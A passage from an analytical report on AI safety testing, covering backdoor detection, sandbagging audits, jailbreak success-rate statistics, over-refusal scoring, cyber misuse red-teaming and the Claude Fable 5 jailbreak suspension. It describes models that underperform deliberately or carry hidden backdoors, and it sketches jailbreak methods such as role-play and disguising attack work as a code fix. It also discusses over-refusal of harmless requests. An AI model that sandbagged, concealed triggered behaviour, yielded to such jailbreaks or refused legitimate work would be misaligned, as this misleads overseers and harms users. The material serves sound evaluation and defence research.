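The scanner's last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour also needs a qualification. Someone worried about a different behaviour, such as leaking passwords, would probably have to design a measure for it.

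### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anthropic built one for the Sleeper Agents models from a single question and two answers. The researchers recorded the activations for "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and then by "yes", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to misbehave. The probe scored 99.3 per cent on a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor above a randomly chosen harmless one.

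The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was so prominent inside these models that many methods would have found it. The researchers suspect that this prominence may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises a similar doubt, that the test models may have been too simple.

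Even a perfect probe would not reveal a model's backdoor before release unless someone happened to enter the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this distinction between finding a trigger and detecting when a backdoor activates. A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, but the operator needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

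A signal that reveals the trigger may not show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the models from switching.

### Auditing exercises

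In an auditing exercise, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In an influential 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective. Because the exercise used only one model and four teams, it shows that an audit can succeed but not how reliably.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise large enough to measure how often an auditor finds a planted behaviour. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each one in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each audit it could name ten suspected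 behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many fragments of text, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-only tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use a helpful tool or to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

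The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but it gave only modest gains on those trained on conversations. An auditor who practised only on models trained on documents would be badly overconfident. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, also showed up in ordinary conversation, so a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger would probably be harder to find.

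In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and an auditing team could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Training a suspect model on a single correct demonstration brought out its full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

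### Planted backdoors and real ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, usually with a fixed phrase that triggers an obvious behaviour. A real attacker could be cleverer, and some vulnerabilities arise without an attacker.

Some evidence already suggests that more sophisticated backdoors would be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional world, such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with a single setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might do better, but it would have little relevant text to analyse. A trigger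 also need not be in the words themselves. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft's research division, describes backdoors that exploit how a model encodes the positions of words. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

Reese and colleagues found that models can also develop natural vulnerabilities, acquiring something like a trigger by accident when they learn a false shortcut from their data. A vision model whose training images show cows only on grass may rely on the grass to identify them. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted backdoor, but the model has no poisoned examples to leak.

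Researchers have to plant backdoors to measure what a detection method misses, because they need to know the right answer. A scanner that fails on simple planted backdoors is not good enough. One that succeeds forces attackers to do more work, and it may catch careless attackers and poisoned models that people pass on unknowingly. Researchers can also make the planted cases harder, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by varying how they trained their models. Reese and colleagues add that some of TrojAI's methods also helped find and repair natural flaws.

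This reply justifies using the scanners, but a clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor, because an attacker can download a published scanner and adjust a model until it passes. The detection rate of 36 in 41 applies to attackers who did not try to evade detection. Like the success rates of static jailbreaks, it probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Why records of origin matter

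A backdoor has to enter through the data, the fine-tuning or the model file. Good records of these, often called provenance, can shorten the list of people who could have tampered with the model, which testing can't do. The records can't show that a model is clean, but they partly make up for what testing can't rule out.

Suppose a company builds an assistant from an established developer's base model, an adapter from an anonymous account and 40,000 support transcripts from a contractor. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that the base model is the one its developer published. The company can ask the contractor who wrote the transcripts and read a sample. Nobody can vouch for the adapter, so the company should replace it or spend most of its inspection budget on it. Without records of where the three components came from, the company would have no reason to suspect one more than another.

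Records of training data also help after someone discovers a backdoor trigger. A developer who kept the data can search it for the trigger phrase, trace the examples containing it to their supplier, and identify other models trained on those examples.

Provenance is weakest for pre-training data. Knowing that a document came from the public web does little to identify who wrote it, and 250 documents are easy to overlook among billions of tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, so even a reputable source is not safe. They also cite work in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would not reveal the poisoning. Fine-tuning data is easier to check because there is much less of it and the developer usually knows who supplied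 it.

The people who most need these records often can't get them. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses, and recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, filters on the running model and continuous monitoring. A customer who buys access through a reseller may know even less. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a customer cannot verify which model is answering without additional mechanisms, and a clean scan of one model is not evidence of safety if the reseller is serving another.

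## Scoring the tests and stating the uncertainty

Franco reported an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan reported 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, and FAR.AI reported 77 per cent for Grok 4.5. These figures cannot be used to rank the three models because they count different things. Franco counted requests that got a harmful answer, Gray Swan counted compromises within 15 attacks, and FAR.AI counted techniques that worked on most requests in at least one domain.

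An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, or of targets successfully attacked, under a stated definition of success and number of attempts. Readers can't interpret the percentage if a report leaves out either the definition or the number of attempts.

### One set of results, six success rates

Suppose testers try five techniques on 20 harmful requests and run each combination ten times, for 1,000 attempts in all. Thirty attempts succeed. Technique A produces 24 of these successes, across five requests. Technique B succeeds twice on one of those five requests and twice on a sixth. Technique C succeeds twice on one of the five requests that A broke, and D and E never succeed.

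| What the testers count | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Successful attempts with the best technique | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Requests that the best technique broke at least once | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Requests that any technique broke at least once | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Techniques that worked at least once | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Techniques that broke at least three quarters of the requests | 0 of 5 | 0% |

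All six rates are correct, and the right one to report depends on the attacker. Someone who tries once, with a technique picked at random, succeeds 3 per cent of the time. Someone who wants one particular answer and will try everything has a 30 per cent chance of getting it. The 0 per cent in the last row is the relevant rate for a would-be weapon maker who needs one technique that works nearly every time. The test plan should specify which rate will be reported, because a developer who chooses after seeing the results can always pick a flattering one.

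Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any response that is not an explicit refusal, while others require a substantive attempt to answer or a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. When they built their benchmark, they sometimes could not reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They attribute this partly to the differing definitions and partly to newer models that resist old attacks better.

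### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation is wrong if *p* is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time on every request has the same average failure rate as one that fails 10 per cent of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest.

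| Attempts per request | Requests broken, if all are equally weak | Requests broken, if only a tenth are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per request doesn't distinguish between these models, although they need different fixes. The first has a general weakness that a patient attacker can exploit for any purpose. The second has a gap in its safeguards, which its developer could find by making many attempts at each request.

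When requests differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many of them repeated attempts will break. Published figures fit this pattern. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the reported attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7 per cent for one attempt. The formula would give 99 per cent for 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63 per cent. For Claude Opus 5, the reported rate was 0.2 per cent for one attempt. The formula would give 3 per cent for 15 attempts, and the reported rate was 2 per cent, although rounding could explain some of that difference.

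The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from each refusal improves. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can know in advance which is larger. Testers should therefore measure success after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, instead of measuring it after one attempt and calculating the rest.

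### When no attack succeeds

If 1,000 independent trials produce no success, the true success rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, all 1,000 trials would fail 37 per cent of the time. At 0.3 per cent, they would all fail only 5 per cent of the time, so 0.3 per cent is the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. For *n* trials without a success, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

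The bound implies a minimum average search cost. If each attempt succeeds 0.3 per cent of the time, an attacker needs about 333 attempts on average. At $10 per attempt, the average search costs at least about $3,300. This figure is easier to use in a security decision than a percentage, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also measures resistance in dollars.

The $3,300 is an average, and at a success rate of 0.3 per cent about one attacker in four would succeed within the first $1,000. The tester also had to spend $10,000 to establish this figure. If testers and attackers pay the same per attempt, a test in which every attack fails can demonstrate an average search cost of only about a third of what the test cost. A developer who wants to show that a jailbreak would cost $1 million therefore has to fund about $3 million of failed attacks or find another kind of evidence.

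All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and in most attack sets they are far from it. Suppose the 1,000 trials were 100 variants of each of ten ideas, such as ten role-play scenarios with the names and settings changed. If the variants of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to 26 per cent. Real variants are less alike than that, but even a weak correlation raises the bound substantially. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and the bound is about 3.3 per cent. The calculation does not cover attack ideas that the testers didn't think of.

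A rate above zero needs an interval too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions would plausibly fall between 74 and 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better.

Two results can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Suppose an old version of a model fails on 10 of 100 attacks, and a new version, tested on the same 100, fails on 4 of those 10 and no others. The intervals for the two failure rates overlap, but the versions differ on six attacks, and the new one does better on all six. If the versions were equally good, all six differences would favour the same version only about 3 per cent of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

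*SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether a cheaper way of running some models also makes them less safe, uses it and corrects for making many comparisons, since one in twenty would look significant by chance. The study also discloses that the researchers chose which comparisons counted as their main test only after two models had run. It then lists the significant changes among the five models that ran afterwards. Few reports on jailbreaks disclose such a late choice, and knowing about it lets the reader discount the early results.

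### When the judge is wrong

Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe ones. It then flags 90 harmful responses and 198 safe ones. The testers report 288 successes, or 2.9 per cent, which is nearly three times the true rate of 1 per cent. More than two thirds of the reported successes are harmless.

With the same judge, a new safeguard that halved the true rate to 0.5 per cent would lower the reported rate only from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

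Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), which is 1 per cent. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected figure a lot. If the false-alarm rate were really 2.5 per cent, the same 288 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.4 per cent. People would have to label roughly 3,000 safe responses to tell a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 2.5.

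Having people read every response the judge flagged is often simpler. This removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the ten harmful responses the judge missed. Those are among the 9,712 responses it passed, and a random sample of 500 from that group would more likely than not contain none of them.

Some judge errors are systematic. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models made by the same company. A judge may also pass a response because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. One judge in *SafeStart* was given only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, so an answer that became harmful only after that point would have counted as safe.

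The standard advice is to compare an automated judge with human judgements on a representative sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends this but excludes red teaming from its scope. The advice matters even more for red teaming, because jailbroken responses can be disguised or written in code.

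### What the MLCommons benchmark measured

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is a careful test, but its results are hard to interpret. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests covering eleven hazards, first plainly and then in jailbroken form. Each jailbreak was a single message that did not adapt to the system's replies. They implemented twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge could not score one of them properly.

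Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the *resilience gap*, defined as the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack.

Neither rate estimates how often these systems give unsafe responses in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the prompts by how systems responded to them. They tried about 12,000 prompts on twelve systems, kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and favored those that most systems handled safely. This gave the attacks refusals to overcome, but it also roughly set how hard the prompts would be without an attack.

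The scoring rule was also broader than some others. The judge gave each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gave practical help. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either scale made the response unsafe. A response that fully endorsed a crime but gave no useful detail therefore counted as a success for the attacker, which it would not under FAR.AI's rule.

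| Hazard | Unsafe responses to plain requests, out of 192 | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 (1.56%) | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 (3.65%) | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 (8.85%) | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 (7.29%) | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 (5.21%) | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 (14.06%) | 22.66% | 8.60 |
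| Defamation | 22 (11.46%) | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 (17.71%) | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 (17.71%) | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 (14.06%) | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 39 (20.31%) | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The gaps were largest for the hazards where systems most reliably refused plain requests. Maple and colleagues explain that these hazards have the most refusals for an attack to overturn. However, each plain-request rate is based on only 192 responses, from 24 requests per hazard put to eight systems. For violent crimes, just three of those responses were unsafe. For sexual content, five fewer unsafe responses to plain requests would have nearly eliminated the negative gap.

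The type of attack made more difference than the type of harm. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a fixed structure did so 32.8 per cent. The rates for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text were all between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent.

The average gap describes few of the systems well. The three smallest had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. None of the 39 models in an earlier MLCommons benchmark had done as well under attack as without one.

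Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot choose between them. The system may not have understood the disguised request, the judge may not have understood a disguised answer, or the system may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the request inside it. The researchers say they may in future send harmless requests in jailbreak form, which would help to separate these explanations because a system that reacts to the form would refuse those requests too.

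The negative gaps are not evidence that these systems are hard to jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues' three attacks, tried on different requests, nearly always worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed set of mostly older attacks can evidently miss weaknesses that a better-chosen attack exposes in minutes.

The judge adds further doubt. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses as unsafe. If the second rate had held throughout the test, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all responses, even if every one had been safe. It flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack, so the correction formula would give an impossible true rate of unsafe responses, minus 42 per cent.

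The labelled sample must therefore have differed from the responses in the full test, perhaps by containing fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It consisted of 859 responses to 15 requests and included no responses to two attacks the researchers added later. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, and one person labelled the rest. Nobody can use the published error rates to calculate how many of the jailbreaks were real.

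Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems against one another. This is reasonable if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system, but they acknowledge that its errors may vary with the length and format of the answers. They also decline to publish each system's results by hazard until they can attach margins of error, because the judge makes errors and 24 requests per hazard, reworked with many attacks, is a small sample.

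### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any report of that rate also has to include the model's rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Testers usually measure over-refusal by sending the model harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines both measures into one score. The company, which benchmarks AI models, uses four public evaluations and one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold against common attack techniques. For each type of harm, it measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, then averages the two rates, giving refusals more weight.

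When a single score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, the weight given to each can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 94 per cent and answers 95 per cent. If refusals count twice as much as answers, A scores 89 and B scores 94. If they count nine times as much, A scores 96 and B still scores 94. A buyer should look at the two components separately, because a bank's help desk and a public chatbot would need different weights.

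Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker could do with each kind of model. However, a difference in scores between a closed and an open model may come from the filters around the closed one rather than from how either was trained. For now, its index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, not subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement.

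In those subjects, scoring by refusal rate can reward bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) assesses each response by whether the model did the right thing, which is often something other than refusing. In the company's example, a model that declines to talk about suicide with a person in a suicidal crisis would score perfectly on a refusal test, but Anthropic considers that refusal a failure, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. Deciding whether a response was appropriate is harder than spotting a refusal, so the judge will probably make more errors.

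### Scoring a whole conversation

Anthropic also argues that single-prompt tests miss harm that develops gradually. In its example, described by Business Standard, a user disguises a romance scam as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, asking a series of questions that could each pass as innocent. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

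If one inappropriate reply fails a whole conversation, longer conversations are harder to pass. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 5 per cent of five-reply conversations and 18 per cent of twenty-reply ones. A report therefore has to give the conversation length. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, uses "ASR@K" for the attack success rate in conversations of K turns, but a reader might take K for the number of attempts. Its researchers generated all 1,300 conversations from scratch at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven.

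The attack success rate also depends on the model that plays the user, since a more skilful one will extract more. Cisco, which sells security products, found in *proprietary problems* (2026) that attacks succeeded in some conversations with every leading closed model it tested. The lowest success rate was 7.89 per cent, for Nova 2 Lite. This figure can be compared with another study's only if both used similar attackers and conversations.

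### What a report must state

ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the system's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For an adversarial test, this means at least the following:

- **The system.** The report should give the exact version, the date, and which filters were on. Cisco ran the same prompts on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on, and the success rate in conversations fell from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. A report that said only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could have given either figure.
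- **The attacker.** Readers need to know the access, skill and budget assumed, whether the attacks were static or adaptive, how many distinct ideas they represent, and which model they were first written to defeat.
- **The count.** The report should say what makes an attack succeed, what the percentage is a percentage of, and how many attempts and turns the attacker had. It should also give the rate for plain requests.
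- **The judge.** Its error rates should come from human labels on responses like those in the test, with the number of labels and of people who made them.
- **Harmless requests.** The refusal rate should come from the same version and settings as the attack success rate.
- **The uncertainty.** The interval should allow for related attacks and repeated use of the same requests. If nothing succeeded, the report should give the upper bound and the amount spent.
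- **Interests.** Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but iAfrica also reports that it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those it ranks. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so there is no sign of favouritism there, but readers should know of the connection.

Two reports that supply all this may still not be comparable. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria and with the same judge, but allows the prompts to vary when measuring the most a model can do. Testers face a similar choice with attacks. They can use identical attacks on every model, which is fair in one sense but favours models that the attacks happen not to suit. Or they can use the same budget to attack each model as best they can, which is closer to what real attackers do but makes the result depend on the testers' skill.

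Full disclosure would also damage the test, because developers could train their models on the published attacks, and it would let criminals use them. ISED proposes giving the sensitive details only to trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute, and keeping part of every test set private. A model that does much better on the public part than on the private part has probably seen the public questions. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks and prompts from the public but keep complete records for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed how they implemented the attacks.

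## Testing safeguards against cyber misuse and rating what gets through

Even an accurate and fully documented attack success rate may not show how much harm the successful attacks could do. In cyber misuse, the harm depends on how well the model can hack, how easily a malicious user can get it to help, and what that user could have done without it.

### Capability and access

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can hack, and a safeguard test measures how hard it is to misuse that ability.

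Suppose model A solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking exercises and costs $10,000 to jailbreak, while model B solves 10 per cent and helps anyone who asks. Capability scores alone and safeguard results alone would give opposite answers about which model is more worrying. A teenager with no money can't afford to jailbreak A and gains little from B. But a gang that expects to make $1 million from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can easily afford to jailbreak A.

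Capabilities can also rise while safeguards stay the same. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models completed 9 per cent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later. If a jailbreak had cost the same at both dates, it would have given an attacker access to much greater cyber capabilities at the second.

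Developers mostly set their cyber thresholds by capability because, the Frontier Model Forum explains, capabilities are easier to measure than risk is to estimate reliably. Capability tests still have to resemble the parts of an attack that matter, so the Forum advises developers to list the steps in an attack (the kill chain) and find those that hold attackers up. If a gang already steals passwords easily but gets stuck once inside a network, a model that writes excellent fraudulent emails will help it very little.

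Testers can combine the two kinds of test by jailbreaking a model with its safeguards on and having it do the hacking exercises. If the model solves 80 per cent of them without safeguards but only 30 per cent when jailbroken, the jailbreak gives an attacker only part of the capability that the first score suggests. This gap is plausible because jailbreaks can make models worse at long tasks. The combined test still doesn't show what the attacker could have done with other tools.

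### Four classes of request

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, and may use exactly the same words. Someone who asks whether a program has a security hole may want to repair it or to break in through it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 should block, sorted into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
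|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
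| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Permission separates a hired penetration tester from a criminal hacker, and a classifier with access only to the conversation can't check it. The prohibited class also includes activities with legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection, but Anthropic blocks help with this because attackers gain much more from it.

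Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests as well as dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocked requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In an invented example, 10,000 people each send one cyber request, and 100 of the requests are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 dangerous requests and 99 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 98 dangerous requests and 792 legitimate ones. The wider margin therefore stops eight more dangerous requests but turns away 693 more people with legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the eight requests would have led to, and on how many of the 693 people were trying to secure something like a hospital or a bank.

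The margin also makes jailbreaks harder to count. Someone who gets a request in the margin past the classifier has defeated a safeguard, but may have obtained nothing that Anthropic considers dangerous. A test that counts every bypass equally will mix these cases with serious failures.

Finding flaws appears in two of the four classes. It is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the flaw, and low-risk if they can. A request to Fable 5 can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model.

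### Scale AI's tests

Oathout and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers and other clients. In September 2026 they tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message. A language model judged the responses and counted one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

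An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44 per cent of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model was under 16 per cent, and the best two were under 1 per cent, or at most 18 prompts.

These results measure how well the safeguards work, so they don't show which model would be most useful to an attacker. Eighteen answers from a very capable model could do more damage than 810 from a weak one. The test also used a fixed set of single messages, so a low rate doesn't mean that nobody can get through. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol using static attacks, but a jailbreak did elicit help with cyberattacks from that model, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

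Oathout and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, in which the model writes and runs programs as a coding agent and cyber experts judge what it built. They cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack roughly thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Scale AI sells tests of this kind, but the case is a good reason to run them.

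The company scores the request and the response separately. Graders rate the request before they read the answer, so that a harmless or dangerous answer doesn't affect how malicious the request looks. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets just an explanation must also write the code.

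Together the two ratings determine how serious the finding is. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked the model to check his own code, but a critical one if he named someone else's system as the target. Graders score the whole conversation because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester. To catch over-refusal, the testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

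This is a sensible way to judge the model's behaviour, because a model can respond only to what it has been told. It is less suited to estimating harm, because an attacker who hides his target and asks about "my code" gets the same scanner as one who names a victim, yet the finding receives a lower rating. For a developer who wants to know what criminals could obtain, the response score on its own is a better measure.

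### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it, and Anthropic then cut off all public access. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

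People disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified this. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got past the safeguards by presenting a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code. The technology news site Techzine reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Attackers had therefore been able to get this help elsewhere for months. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and Techzine's writer agrees but admits to knowing very little about the specifics.

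Techzine also repeats a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If the claim is true, the government's alarm at a trivial way past the safeguards of a closely related model is easier to understand. The bypass was worth taking seriously until someone had established how much it unlocked.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular flaws in the reports gave attackers little they didn't already have. But the same jailbreak, used on better-defended software, might have got Fable 5 to find flaws that Kimi K2.7 would miss. To find out, testers would have to try the jailbreak on tasks that the weaker models fail.

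Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the reported technique, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). That is a good result against a known attack but weak evidence that the classifier would block variations on it. The wider safety margin also blocks more of defenders' requests. The affair seems to have affected other developers too. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the full public release of its GPT-5.6 models and released them in stages.

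### Two scales for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Security engineers have long rated the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar standard because nobody will ever fully solve the problem, so organisations must decide what to fix first.

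Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and several of its competitors, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's framework in detail and calls the two documents strikingly similar. Both use the same four questions to rate jailbreaks.

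| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The top score is for expert-level output, or for greatly speeding up experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 if existing tools do as well; 3 if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
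| How easily can someone put it to use? | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a knowledgeable person must steer it; 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| How easily can an attacker find it? | Full score if it is public; 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | 0 if finding it takes great expense or special access; 3 if anyone can look it up |

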